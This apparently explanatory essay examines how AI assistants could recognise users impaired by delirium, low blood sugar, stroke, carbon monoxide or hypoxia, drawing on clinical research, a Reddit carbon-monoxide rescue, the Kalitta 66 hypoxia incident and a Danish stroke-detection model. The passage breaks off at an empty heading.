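# AI Assistants and Users Whose Judgment Is Impaired by an Unrecognized Condition

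## Conditions that impair judgment without the person noticing

Acute impairment is a loss of normal reasoning, attention or memory that develops within minutes to days, usually from a bodily cause. Low blood sugar, stroke, infection, liver failure, drugs and poisons such as carbon monoxide can produce it. How well the person recovers often depends on how soon somebody notices the impairment. Stroke treatment, for instance, works far better in the first hours.

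A person with such a condition is badly placed to notice it. Noticing that one's own thinking has gone wrong takes attention, memory and some comparison with how one usually is, and the condition impairs those same functions. Someone whose brain is short of sugar or oxygen has to use that brain to judge whether anything is wrong, and may well conclude that all is fine.

Other people usually notice the impairment. In *What prompts patients to present with delirium?*, Gibb, Krywonos and colleagues (2021) traced who had sought help for 60 older people admitted to a large hospital with delirium, a sudden, fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness. Family members had sought help in 63% of cases and paid carers in 10%. In one case, the patient phoned the ambulance. The sample includes only people who reached the hospital, so it doesn't show what happens to those whom nobody is watching.

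Some of those callers had noticed the trouble over the telephone. One heard rambling, and another heard sentences that broke off. A person who lives alone may spend an hour typing or talking to a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, on a day when they speak to nobody else. Whether the assistant could notice what a relative notices on the phone depends first on how much each condition shows in what the person says or types.

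### The conditions in outline

Delirium is better understood as a result of many conditions than as a separate cause of impaired judgment. The review *Delirium* distinguishes delirium, the syndrome that an observer sees, from acute encephalopathy, the underlying widespread disturbance of the brain, which usually develops within hours to a few days. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but inflammation, a poor supply of oxygen or glucose, and disrupted chemical signalling probably all contribute. People with the hyperactive form are restless and may hallucinate, while those with the hypoactive, or quiet, form become slow and sleepy and say little. Many people alternate between the two.

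Delirium can also affect speech and writing. *Investigating speech and language impairments in delirium* (Green, Reivonen and colleagues, 2018) compared 15 hospital patients with delirium, 15 with dementia alone and 15 with neither. When asked simple questions, such as what had brought them to hospital, the delirious patients gave less relevant replies than the unimpaired ones. When they described a picture, their utterances were shorter than those of both other groups. Nine of the 15 delirious patients also had dementia, so these differences may not be due to delirium alone. An older study that Green and colleagues cite found disturbed writing in almost every delirious patient, including badly formed letters and errors of spelling and punctuation. Typing would hide the badly formed letters, and autocorrect would fix many of the other errors. *The neuropsychology of delirium* cites another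 study in which a little over half of delirious patients had abnormal language, so a large minority would have sounded normal.

Low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, deprives the brain of its main fuel and can develop in minutes. It mostly affects people who take insulin or certain other diabetes drugs. Amiel (2021), in *The consequences of hypoglycaemia*, puts the level at which thinking suffers at about 3 mmol/l. Sweating, trembling and a pounding heart normally start before that and prompt the person to eat. But repeated lows reduce the glucose level at which these symptoms start, sometimes to below the level at which thinking deteriorates, which changes much less. The symptoms then appear only after the person has lost the judgment needed to treat the low with sugar. Abrahamian, Salamon and colleagues (2023), in *Diabetes mellitus und Straßenverkehr*, estimate that 25% of people with type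 1 diabetes and 10% of those with type 2 have impaired awareness of low blood sugar. Other people see slowness, confusion or irrational behaviour. The effect on language can be subtle. Healio (2015) reported a study of 40 adults, half of them with type 1 diabetes, in which low blood sugar worsened working memory and made people worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

In a stroke, a clot or a bleed cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, usually within minutes, and the effects depend on which part. Damage to the language areas causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. *Aphasic Dystextia as Presenting Feature of Ischemic Stroke in a Pediatric Patient* (Lakhotia, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2016) describes a 17-year-old who woke with a clumsy right hand and could not speak in coherent sentences. Her mother asked her to text instead. The message was jumbled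 and repetitive, but it included "something is wrong" and "I can't think", so she knew that she was impaired.

Many stroke patients do not realise that they are having a stroke. *I didn't even wonder why I was on the floor* (Busetto, Stang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 28 German patients about a month after their strokes. Five had recognised the stroke or strongly suspected it. Eight had noticed their symptoms but had no idea what they were. Another eight had been unconscious or too confused to notice, or could not remember. The woman quoted in the title knew the stroke test of holding up both arms, but did not think to try it on herself. She felt comfortably sleepy and wondered mildly why she could not get up.

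Infection usually impairs judgment more slowly, over hours to days. Inflammation, fever and low oxygen disturb the brain even when the infection is elsewhere, such as the lungs or bladder, and older people are the most vulnerable. *Five-Decade Prevalence of Delirium in Pneumonia, Risk Factors, and Associated Mortality* reports a delirium rate of up to 40% among pneumonia patients in the studies at low risk of bias. The person may seem vague, drowsy or suspicious, and their awareness fluctuates along with the symptoms.

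In liver failure, ammonia and other waste that the liver normally clears reach the brain and slow it down. This can develop over hours or weeks. The first signs tend to be poor concentration, a reversed sleep pattern and small personality changes, followed by slurred speech and disorientation. In the mild stage, the patient often doesn't notice any change, but a partner does.

Alcohol, sedatives, opioids and other drugs directly interfere with signalling between nerve cells within minutes to an hour or two of a dose. Speech slows and slurs, and messages become repetitive or unguarded. Intoxicated people generally know that they have taken something but misjudge how much it has affected them. Poisoning is harder to recognize, because someone who breathes in carbon monoxide or slowly accumulates bromide cannot recall a dose that would explain the change.

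### Insight and its loss

Insight is a person's awareness that their own mind is not working normally. Neurologists call the loss of insight through brain disease anosognosia. *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders* (Pia, Amador and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the term first meant unawareness of a neurological deficit and now also covers unawareness of cognitive and psychiatric symptoms. The classic patient is paralysed on one side and denies it. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports anosognosia in 10–18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. The damage is usually in the right half of the brain. One theory is that the brain normally compares intended movements with actual ones, and that the stroke has stopped it from doing so. Patients may also give reasons for their failures. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes people who miss every target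 on the left of a page and explain that they were tired or that the task was boring.

In most people, language depends on the left half of the brain, so the strokes most likely to leave a person unaware of their impairment, those on the right, tend to leave their sentences intact. This makes these strokes hard to notice for anyone who works from text. The girl with the garbled text message had a stroke on the left, and she could still report that something was wrong.

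Impaired people do sometimes notice that something is wrong, though. Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026), in *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, interviewed 77 older patients after their delirium had cleared, and 66 recalled having felt confused. The proportion is probably lower among delirium patients in general, because these patients were well enough to be interviewed and only six had had the purely quiet form. Patients can also feel confused without understanding why, and one had concluded that the hospital was a fake and its staff were murderers.

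Even people who notice that they are impaired may not act on it. Abrahamian and colleagues describe an experiment in which 37 people with type 1 diabetes drove a simulator while their blood sugar fell. Their driving suffered at all three levels of low blood sugar, and they were aware of it. But they took corrective action only once their blood sugar had dropped below 50 mg/dl (about 2.8 mmol/l), which is already under the level at which thinking suffers. An assistant can therefore learn something from a user who answers "yes, a bit foggy", but rather little from one who answers "I'm fine".

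### How often clinicians miss delirium

Trained staff miss many cases of delirium, even at the bedside. In *Delirium screening in the emergency department* (Meged-Book, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024), two specially trained doctors at a large Israeli emergency department used a short standard test to screen 451 patients aged 65 or over, and 67 (14.9%) screened positive. Over the same two months, the regular staff diagnosed delirium in 1.6–1.9% of the older patients whom the two doctors had not screened. The groups were of similar age, so unless they differed in some other way, the staff were recording perhaps one case in eight.

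Some of that gap may exist because staff noticed the problem but didn't name it. They had described confusion in 35 of the 67 patients who screened positive, although the screeners passed on their results and may have prompted some of those notes. Earlier, the researchers had spent three months handing out information and posting reminders, and the diagnosis rate barely moved. They contrast this with a study elsewhere in which introducing a brief routine test raised the rate from zero to 16%. If that comparison holds, giving people specific questions to ask works much better than telling them to be alert.

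Hypoactive delirium, the quiet form, is missed most often. In *Investigation into detection and treatment rates of hyperactive and hypoactive delirium*, intensive-care and high-dependency staff had detected 13 of 17 hyperactive cases (76%) but only 4 of 15 hypoactive ones (27%). The numbers are small, but the direction is consistent with other research. According to *A Clinical Update on Delirium*, staff can miss such cases because they mistake a compliant patient for a clear-headed one or explain the change away ("he's only tired"). In a chat window, the quiet form would look like shorter messages and longer gaps, or like a user who has gone to do something else.

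### Telling acute impairment from everything else

Long-standing impairment, such as dementia or an old brain injury, can produce the same muddled message. Delirium differs from dementia in its speed of onset, developing over hours or days rather than months or years, according to Hawaii Pacific Health's *Recognizing Delirium*, a checklist for carers. Lack of awareness does not distinguish the two. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* cites estimates that 20–80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia are unaware of their deficits. People with dementia can also become delirious. Among the Israeli patients, 30 of the 68 with dementia were delirious, compared with about 10% of the rest. A confused message from a user with known dementia may therefore reflect their usual state or be the first sign of a new illness such as pneumonia.

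People without any such condition can also seem impaired. Someone who is merely mistaken reasons normally from a false premise and can usually follow a correction. An eccentric has probably held the odd opinion for years. A novelist may paste in a delirious monologue and then ask lucidly for edits, and someone who is joking will stop when asked. People writing in a second language make agreement errors, as people with low blood sugar do, but they make them consistently over time. Tiredness is the hardest to distinguish from such a condition, because tired people do lose attention and because patients and families often describe the start of something more serious as tiredness.

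Nearly all of these distinctions require a personal baseline, a record of how the person normally speaks, writes or performs. Lakhotia and colleagues say that texting has so few rules that a garbled message is informative only if it departs from the sender's own habits, and even then autocorrect or alcohol may be the cause.

### What an assistant can and cannot observe

In a typed conversation, an assistant can draw on the user's errors, repeated questions and lost threads, as well as the content, which may include a passing mention of a headache, a fall or a new prescription. It may also have timing, if the product gives the model access to the clock. Speech can also reveal slurring, pace, pauses and breathlessness, but most of this is lost if the product transcribes the speech before the model receives it. If the user has left a memory feature on, earlier conversations can provide a baseline.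 Stored messages have already helped doctors. Lakhotia and colleagues mention a patient whose series of texts showed when symptoms began, precisely enough to allow clot-dissolving treatment.

Without a camera, an assistant cannot see a face droop or a person stagger. It also cannot take a pulse or a temperature, smell alcohol, or tell whether someone else is in the room and has a headache too. These gaps are serious because relatives interviewed by Busetto and colleagues recognised strokes partly from a drooping mouth or from someone's failure to get up, and the first changes families reported to Gibb and colleagues included falls, drowsiness and uneaten meals.

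An assistant can look for impairment in two ways. In passive detection, it infers impairment from what the person says or types anyway. In an elicited test, it gives the person a question or task to measure how their mind is working. The carers' checklist has four such questions, including whether a stone will float on water. It treats two or more wrong answers as a possible sign of delirium if the person could have answered those questions correctly before.

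### Measuring a detector

A detection method's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of unaffected cases it wrongly flags, which equals one minus specificity. *Delirium prevalence and incidence in acutely admitted older patients* (Hella, Soennesyn and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 4AT, a bedside test that takes a couple of minutes, in a Norwegian emergency department. The test flagged 23 of 33 patients with delirium, a sensitivity of 70%, and 2 of 207 without it, a false positive rate of 1%. The specialists who made the final diagnosis could see the test results in the records, which probably makes the test look somewhat more accurate than it is.

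The base rate is the share of conversations or people in which the condition is present. It depends on the setting, not the detector. *The consistent burden in published estimates of delirium occurrence in medical inpatients* reports that 23% of adult medical inpatients have delirium. The share must be far smaller among people chatting to an assistant on a given day.

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It is the number that matters to whoever has to act on an alarm, and it follows from the other three:

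PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that an alarm is correct is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms, true and false. When a condition is rarer, there are fewer true alarms among a given number of people monitored, but the number of false alarms stays roughly constant. The same detector can therefore work well on a hospital ward while most of its alarms are false in the general public.

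### Decision-making capacity

A person correctly identified as impaired may still be able to make their own decisions. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Someone with mild delirium may be able to choose whom to phone but not weigh the risks of an operation, and may be able to do both by the evening.

The law in many countries presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity to show this on the balance of probabilities, and to show that it results from a disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. The Act also bars people from inferring incapacity merely from an unwise decision. These rules protect people who are eccentric or stubborn, but they equally protect a man with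 low blood sugar who insists that he is fine to drive, until somebody has assessed whether he can still weigh that decision.

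## A poisoned tenant and an oxygen-starved pilot, noticed from a distance

People who cannot tell that they are impaired can often still describe what is happening to them, and a listener may recognize the impairment from that description. A stranger on Reddit did so in one case, and two air traffic controllers did so over the radio in another, though none of them could see or examine the person. The tenant had asked for legal advice about his landlord and the pilot for directions to his destination, and a good answer to either question would have left the person in danger.

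### The notes in the flat

The Mary Sue's *I Think About This Real-Life Scary Story From Reddit* quotes the post at length. On 1 May, a user called RBradbury1920 asked r/legaladvice, a forum for legal questions, about notes that kept appearing in his flat. On 15 April he had found a sticky note on his desk, in handwriting that wasn't his, reminding him of errands he had told nobody about. Four days later another note told him to save his documents. He set up a webcam to record any movement at the desk. On 28 April a third note said that the landlord wouldn't let the writer talk to him. The webcam folder held nothing from that night, and somebody had emptied the computer's recycling bin. He then found a blank note on the outside of his door, and more on his neighbours' doors. He found an old letter from the landlord and thought its handwriting was identical to that on the earlier notes.

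The message was orderly and included dates, and its grammar showed no sign of impairment. The poster even saw the main weakness in his case, which was that the police might think he had faked the notes because they were on his paper and in his ink.

A user called Kakkerlak replied that the poster was probably writing the notes himself and forgetting. Kakkerlak suggested a dissociative disorder or carbon monoxide as possible causes, asked whether the narrow, windowless bedroom had enough ventilation, and added that the gas would also cause really bad headaches. The poster answered that he did have them, and that he owned a carbon monoxide detector, still in its box. When he plugged in a detector in the bedroom, it read 100 parts per million (ppm). LADbible's *Man had life saved by social media* includes his later account that the flat was above a garage.

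All of this comes from the poster himself, who used a pseudonym. The Mary Sue and LADbible retell what he wrote, and neither mentions a blood test, a doctor or a gas engineer.

### From odd notes to a gas leak

Kakkerlak did not spell out every step, but the details point fairly directly to memory loss. Whoever wrote the first note knew about errands that the poster had mentioned to nobody. They used his pen and notepad, left no sign of a break-in, and knew about the webcam. A landlord with a key could have managed some of this, but could hardly have known about the errands and had no obvious reason to remind a tenant to save his documents. The poster fitted every detail, and if he sincerely did not remember writing the notes, he was losing stretches of memory.

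Kakkerlak needed outside knowledge to connect the memory loss to gas. He was an engineer with some experience of carbon monoxide, and he told the Boston radio station WBUR that he had looked through the poster's older messages. In one, the poster had asked an interior design forum how to fit a desk and a bed into a very narrow, windowless room. If gas was collecting in that room, the poster should also have had headaches, which he had not mentioned.

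The tenant's "yes" when asked about headaches was weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems. Afzal, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, report headache in up to 84% of cases, but many frightened people who sleep badly also have headaches. If 30% of them do (a guess), his answer multiplies the odds of poisoning by a little under three.

Several other explanations were still possible. The poster might have written the note half asleep, as he first assumed, or had the dissociative disorder Kakkerlak suggested. Alcohol, a sedative or a seizure could also have left a gap in his memory. An intruder was unlikely but possible. He might also have made the story up, since he had named himself after a writer of uncanny stories, though Kakkerlak thought he seemed sincere. Carbon monoxide may not have been the most likely explanation on the evidence in the thread, but it could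 have killed him in his sleep, and he could test for it in a few minutes.

### How carbon monoxide starves the brain

Fuel that burns with too little oxygen gives off carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour, smell or taste. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, binds carbon monoxide 200–250 times as strongly as it binds oxygen, according to Afzal and colleagues. This forms carboxyhaemoglobin, which carries less oxygen and releases it less readily, so less oxygen reaches the brain. The gas also blocks an enzyme that cells need to turn oxygen into energy. Another review, *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning: From Occupational Health to Emergency Medicine*, holds that this direct damage to tissue matters far more than the blood's reduced capacity to carry oxygen. If so, the level of carboxyhaemoglobin in the blood is only a rough guide to how impaired somebody is.

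The brain suffers early because it uses so much oxygen. Scans of poisoned patients often show damage in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. *Impact of Hyperbaric Oxygen Therapy on Cognitive Functions* cites research in which up to 45% of patients had trouble with memory, attention and concentration. An ordinary fingertip oxygen meter may show a normal reading despite the poisoning, because it cannot distinguish carboxyhaemoglobin from haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

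Whether 100 ppm is enough to explain the notes is a harder question. Alter, Dayan and Fleminger (2026), in *Parametric Evaluation of the CFK and the MIL-STD-1472 Equations*, checked two standard formulas against blood samples from soldiers firing guns inside armoured vehicles, and both predicted the blood levels well. In the simpler formula, the level climbs towards a ceiling that depends on the concentration in the air. At 100 ppm the ceiling is about 15.5% carboxyhaemoglobin (218 × 100 ÷ 1,403, ignoring the small amount that the body makes itself). In a resting person the remaining gap halves roughly every 305 minutes. For somebody who starts the night at 1%:

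Level after *t* minutes = 1% × 2^(−*t*/305) + 15.5% × (1 − 2^(−*t*/305))

Eight hours of sleep in that bedroom would raise a person's carboxyhemoglobin to about 11%. Afzal and colleagues give under 2% as normal for non-smokers, treat levels above 10–15% as a sign of poisoning, and call levels above 25% serious. One night would therefore bring a sleeper to the lower edge of the poisoning range, and a day or two indoors would raise the level a little more.

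That makes headaches and poor concentration quite believable. Volunteers in *Decreased blood pressure associated with in-vehicle exposure to carbon monoxide* were drowsier and less able to focus after breathing only 30 or 70 ppm. Two weeks of writing notes and forgetting them is more surprising, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which The Mary Sue quotes, associates disorientation with 150–200 ppm. The concentration may have been higher on other nights, perhaps because the gas came from cars in the garage, or something else may have contributed. The poster's carbon monoxide reading is decent evidence of a leak but weaker evidence that the leak explains every note.

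### When a cheap check is worth making

Kakkerlak did not need to settle any of this before recommending a detector. Suppose that the chance of a leak was only 1%, that a detector costs $30 and that it would catch a leak nine times out of ten. Suppose also that an undiscovered leak has a 2% chance of killing the tenant, and that a death counts as a loss of $5 million. These numbers are illustrative, although the 2% sits in the middle of the 1–3% fatality rate that Afzal and colleagues give for poisonings in the United States. Then:

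Expected saving = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $900

The check is worth thirty times its cost and would still break even if the chance of a leak were 1 in 3,000. It would be worth even more if we counted lasting brain damage as well as death. This tenant had also already paid for a detector.

A listener with a weak suspicion can start with a cheap check and save the expensive response for when there is evidence to support it. If an emergency call-out costs $1,000 and is just as good at finding leaks, it breaks even when the chance of a leak is about 1 in 90, so a 1% suspicion falls slightly short. After a reading of 100 ppm, the call-out is clearly worth it.

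Kakkerlak's suggestion to plug in a detector would also have done little harm if he had been wrong. He wasn't accusing anyone, and the tenant could follow the suggestion while still believing that his landlord was stalking him. Telling a frightened man that he was mentally ill might well have ended the conversation.

Even a harmless check for carbon monoxide can give false reassurance. According to *Carbon Monoxide: A Pleiotropic Redox Regulator of Life and Death*, alarms sound at levels that threaten life, while lower levels over a long period can also make people ill. A silent alarm is therefore less reassuring than a low reading on a display, and a low reading on one evening is weak evidence against a leak that comes and goes. Anybody who is already very unwell should get outside and phone for help rather than stay indoors to take a reading, because 3,200 ppm can kill in about 30 minutes,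 according to the Polish toxicologists' statement *Management of Acute Intoxication with Carbon Monoxide*.

### A household with an explanation for everything

aelerinya's *A multi-level postmortem of how our whole house got badly poisoned* helps explain how a man with bad headaches could leave a carbon monoxide detector in its box. It is a first-hand account from a shared house in France, where the rent was low and the landlord hired the cheapest contractors. The contractors squeezed a solar heater in beside the gas heater, removed a support from the gas heater's exhaust pipe and put the pipe under strain. The residents could have objected, but arguing with the landlord was tiresome. A technician inspected the heater a few months before the accident and missed the problem.

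Then the pipe came loose. Two residents separately saw it, but neither mentioned it because the whole house was shoddy and this looked no worse than the rest. When a reader suggested in the comments on *A multi-level postmortem* that one of them learn how heaters work, he replied that he had trained as an engineer and could have modelled the whole system, including the chemistry. But he had only gone down to reset the heater, as he did every few days. He noticed a bad smell and a crooked pipe, briefly wondered whether it had always been like that, and carried on.

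The symptoms were just as easy to explain. One resident often had migraines and assumed this was another. A second felt weak and blamed food poisoning or a cold. A third had a wonderful meditation session, full of universal love, and the others congratulated them on their progress. Nobody connected the symptoms with the building, because the gas takes hours to leave the blood and going out didn't bring relief. Some residents, including the writer, felt fine. Those who had spent the most time in the living room had about five times as much of the gas in their blood as those who came home only to sleep.

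Five of them were in the living room one morning and mentioned, one after another, that they felt off. They concluded at once that their symptoms must share a cause, and soon worked out what it was. By then they were barely able to get help. In the comments on *Basics of How Not to Die*, a more light-hearted post from the same household, the resident who phoned the emergency services recalls speaking at about one word per second. When the operator asked whether there was a smell in the room, the caller could not understand the question, repeated it to the others and finally handed over the phone. Nobody suffered lasting effects.

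aelerinya wrote this a year later and knew how it ended, which makes every ignored sign look more telling than it was. Most crooked pipes and most headaches come to nothing. One reader of *Basics of How Not to Die* complained that it treated vigilance as free, when caution also costs time and makes people anxious, and said that "the numbers matter".

Afzal and colleagues estimate that the United States has around 50,000 cases of carbon monoxide poisoning a year, or roughly 150 per million people. If each case lasts four days, fewer than two people in a million have it at any moment. Suppose 84% of them would mention a headache, as would 10% of everyone else. By the formula for positive predictive value, about 1 in 70,000 people who mention a headache would then have carbon monoxide poisoning. Official counts miss some cases, but the true number would have to be more than twenty times higher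 for buying a $30 detector to break even. On these assumptions, an assistant should not tell everyone who mentions a headache to buy one.

An assistant can start with an easy question, such as whether anyone else in the house feels ill or whether the headache started after the heating came on. A "yes" makes poisoning much more likely. Afzal and colleagues advise doctors to be especially suspicious when several people in the same place have the same complaint, which is how the French household solved its problem. The Reddit poster presumably slept alone and had no one to compare symptoms with, but he had unexplained memory gaps and a windowless bedroom, a combination much rarer than a headache.

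### Kalitta 66

The second case unfolded in minutes. On 26 July 2008 a Learjet 25 with two crew, call sign Kalitta 66, was flying cargo from Manassas, Virginia, to Ypsilanti, Michigan, at 32,000 feet. The air there is too thin to keep people conscious for long, so the crew depended on a pressurised cabin or oxygen masks. The cabin evidently lost pressure, and both men developed hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues. Nobody has established why the pressure failed. Fear of Landing's *Hypoxia on Kalitta 66* notes that there was no formal report, so nearly everything known comes from the controllers' side.

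Jay McCombs, a controller at Cleveland Center, had just taken over the flight. According to the transcript of *Edited Audio from Flight Assist* (2016), published by the controllers' union NATCA, he first thought the trouble was a sticking microphone. The captain's words were slow, slurred and hard to make out over the sirens in the cockpit. When the captain declared an emergency, a pilot in another aircraft had to repeat it for McCombs, and described it as a problem with the flight controls. McCombs asked the captain what he intended to do, and the captain asked for a course to Ypsilanti, which McCombs heard as Cincinnati.

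When asked what other help he needed, the captain said he could not control his altitude, airspeed or heading, then added, "Other than that, everything A-OK." McCombs offered him Pittsburgh, about 50 miles away, and Cleveland, about 80. The captain preferred to continue to his destination and said he was "slowly, ever so slowly" regaining control.

A second controller, Stephanie Bevins, had plugged in her own headset to listen. According to NATCA's *5th Annual Archie League Medal of Safety Awards* (2009), she went through the symptoms, concluded that the captain was hypoxic and knew that the aircraft had to descend. McCombs told him to descend to 26,000 feet if he was able. "Descending now," the captain answered. The edited recording leaves out the later orders. The captain's speech grew clearer as the aircraft descended, and at about 11,000 feet he sounded normal. The first officer, who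 had been unconscious with his arm jerking against the controls, was back on the radio and reported the aircraft stable. McCombs cleared them to Ypsilanti at 11,000 feet, where the air was thick enough to breathe.

In the transcript, the captain answered most of the questions, sometimes at length, but his answers were bad. This differs somewhat from the union's account, which says that he could not answer questions and responded only to direct commands. He could repeat what he wanted but could not see that it no longer made sense. He could carry out a short instruction that someone else had thought of. AVweb's *What Hypoxia Sounds Like* points out that descending would have saved him, but he neither descended on his own nor asked to.

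AVweb also observes that nobody says "hypoxia" until 3 minutes 24 seconds into the recording, and argues that better-trained controllers would have been quicker. That is probably right, but the timing exaggerates the delay, because McCombs had already ordered the descent. He said the word while asking a colleague to approve a turn, and in the published transcript he never says it to the captain. The captain could follow the order without accepting that his brain was failing, because pilots follow orders to descend every day.

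### Insight and speech under hypoxia

Pilots learn about "time of useful consciousness", the period after losing oxygen in which a person can still make sensible decisions and correct the problem. It ends well before the person passes out. The usual training figures are three to five minutes at 25,000 feet and one to two minutes at 30,000. The Kalitta captain was talking for longer than that, so the cabin may have kept some of its pressure. The first officer's arm kept knocking out the autopilot, so the captain had to fly by hand, and the union believes the effort kept him awake. That is plausible, but nobody could test it.

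Hypoxia is dangerous partly because it can be pleasant. Fear of Landing describes a sense of well-being that hides the onset and leaves people indifferent to what is going wrong. To demonstrate this, instructors pump air out of a sealed altitude chamber to simulate 25,000 feet, then ask half the trainees inside to remove their masks. AVweb's writer watched a man go into convulsions during one session. An instructor put the man's mask back on, and he recovered within seconds, with no idea that anything had happened. Convulsions can themselves erase memory, so this anecdote is little evidence of how much insight people keep in milder hypoxia.

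The training depends on pilots keeping some insight when their oxygen first runs low. Early symptoms differ from person to person, so the aim is to teach each pilot to recognize their own in time to act. The AVweb writer later trained in a simulator, wearing a mask that supplied less oxygen, and found that his were lightheadedness and sweating. These symptoms are a warning, like the sweating and trembling that people with diabetes can get when their blood sugar is low, and a pilot who misses them may not get another.

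The other sign is speech, for which recordings of real flights provide useful but unsystematic evidence. ABC News' *Texas Air Traffic Controller Saves Pilot's Life* (2013) describes a rescue in which the clue was heavy breathing. East Idaho News' *Air traffic controller from eastern Idaho given industry award for rescuing pilot* describes one in which the clue was a pilot's slow responses at 24,000 feet. The pilot sounded coherent again at 15,000. As with Kalitta 66, the pilot's speech recovered as the aircraft descended, which is fairly good evidence that lack of oxygen had been the trouble.

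### What each listener had to go on

The tenant knew that strange things were happening in his flat, and the captain knew that he could not control his aircraft, but both blamed something outside themselves. An assistant that waits for users to say they feel confused would have missed both men, because one complained about his landlord and the other about his aeroplane.

The content of the tenant's writing was the only clue to his impairment. His sentences were sound, so a detector that counted errors or measured typing speed would have found little. The captain's impairment showed mostly in his slurred speech, which suggested that the problem was with him rather than the aircraft. Typed out, his messages could pass for those of a calm pilot with a mechanical fault, apart from his remark that all was otherwise well and his refusal of a nearer airport.

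Kakkerlak was a stranger who knew about carbon monoxide and had the patience to read old posts. The controllers were professionals who had listened to pilots for years. *A Serious Case of Hypoxia*, a forum post that reproduces a report in the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, says that Bevins had worked at the centre since 1998 and McCombs since 1987. They did not need a baseline for the individual pilot, as the telephone agent for cancer patients in a later section does, because pilots talk to controllers in brisk, standard phrases, and one who drawls stands out. People chatting to an assistant have no such common style. Even with that advantage, it was Bevins who made the diagnosis, because McCombs was busy decoding the captain's words and trying to give him what he had asked for, while she was free to listen to how he sounded.

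Each man got help he could still use. The tenant's memory was failing, but he could still reason well enough to weigh a suggestion, see that it fitted his headaches and fetch the detector. The captain could not have weighed a suggestion, so he needed a short, familiar order from someone he was used to obeying. An assistant can keep its instructions short, but it lacks that authority, and a confused user may ignore it or argue. It might then have to involve another person, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature does.

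The descent also tested for the suspected cause while treating it. It would have done little harm if Bevins was wrong, since an aircraft in trouble would have to come down anyway. It was riskier than plugging in a detector, because a crew with a real control failure might have wanted to keep its altitude.

Both stories are famous because they ended well, and neither shows how often listeners miss such signs or raise false alarms. The union gives medals for rescues, but the *Plain Dealer* report mentions four fatal crashes from hypoxia since 2004. A distant listener also depends on the person to keep talking. In October 1999, another Learjet took off from Orlando for Dallas, and its crew stopped answering the radio within 15 minutes. According to Code7700's *Case Study LR35 N47BA*, the plane crashed nearly four hours after takeoff, and everyone on board died.

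## Spotting strokes in calls to a Danish medical helpline

Researchers can count how often listeners miss a caller's stroke and how often they wrongly suspect one, because hospitals later establish who had a stroke. Copenhagen is well suited to this because its emergency medical service records calls, and every Danish resident has an identification number that links a call to the national stroke register.

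*Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay, primary hospital admission* covers 3,546 Danish patients who had a stroke caused by a clot and called within three hours of their first symptoms. When the dispatcher recognised the stroke, the delay before hospital was about 33 minutes shorter. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, severity and earlier strokes, but strokes with obvious symptoms may also be quicker to deal with for other reasons.

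### How the Copenhagen software works

People in Copenhagen dial 1-1-2 in a medical emergency and the 1813 helpline for problems that are not life-threatening but cannot wait until their own doctor is available. Nurses, paramedics and doctors answer both lines, record what they suspect and can send an ambulance. About one call in 400 to 1813 concerns a stroke. Presumably many of those callers do not realise how serious the problem is, or they would have dialled 1-1-2.

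Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, trained software to recognize strokes in helpline calls. Their training data from 2015 to 2020 included about 1.39 million helpline calls, 3,471 of them about strokes. They added nearly 156,000 emergency calls, including another 3,899 about strokes, and the software did worse without the emergency calls. They kept the calls from 2021 for testing.

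A speech recognition model, trained on 173 hours of hand-transcribed emergency calls, turns the recording into text. A text classifier then receives a list of the words and word fragments that occur in the call, so it does not follow the conversation as a reader would. Five small neural networks each score the list, and the software combines their scores into one between 0 and 1. It flags the call if the result passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that the balance between misses and false alarms would resemble the call-takers' own. They also tried more elaborate networks, including a Danish language model, but these did no better, perhaps because a few thousand strokes were too few to learn from.

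The researchers looked up each patient in the register to decide which calls were really about a stroke. They counted a call if the symptoms began no more than 72 hours before it or 24 hours after it. They considered a stroke recognised only if the call-taker chose the stroke category and sent a suitable ambulance.

### More strokes, fewer false alarms

The test set had 344,030 calls, of which 757 concerned strokes. The call-takers had a sensitivity of 52.7% and a PPV of 17.1%, compared with 63.0% and 24.9% for the model. The model flagged about 1,915 calls, of which about 477 were strokes, while the call-takers flagged about 2,340, of which about 399 were strokes. The model caught about 78 more strokes and raised about 500 fewer false alarms. With a lower threshold, it could have caught about 73% of the strokes and still had a higher PPV than the call-takers.

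The model performed better for older patients. Its sensitivity was 66.3% for patients aged 65 or over and 54.1% for younger adults, and its PPV was 31.6% and 14.5% respectively. The call-takers' sensitivity was similar in both groups (53.5% and 50.5%), but their PPV was 23.7% for older patients and only 9.4% for younger adults. Stroke is about twelve times as common in the older group, so an alarm about an older patient is more likely to be right.

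The model's sensitivity was almost equal for men and women (63.7% and 62.3%), but its PPV was 28.1% for men and 21.9% for women. The gap in PPV was a little wider for call-takers, at 21.0% for men and 13.9% for women. Wenstrup and colleagues suggest that women's symptoms may be harder to identify, or that the model copied a bias of the call-takers. But the difference in base rates alone is enough to explain the model's gap. Strokes made up 0.27% of men's calls and 0.18% of women's. If strokes had been as common in women's calls as in men's, the same error rates would have given a PPV of about 29% for women.

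The researchers had no data on callers' accents, dialects or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software works worse for some groups of callers.

### The word "ambulance"

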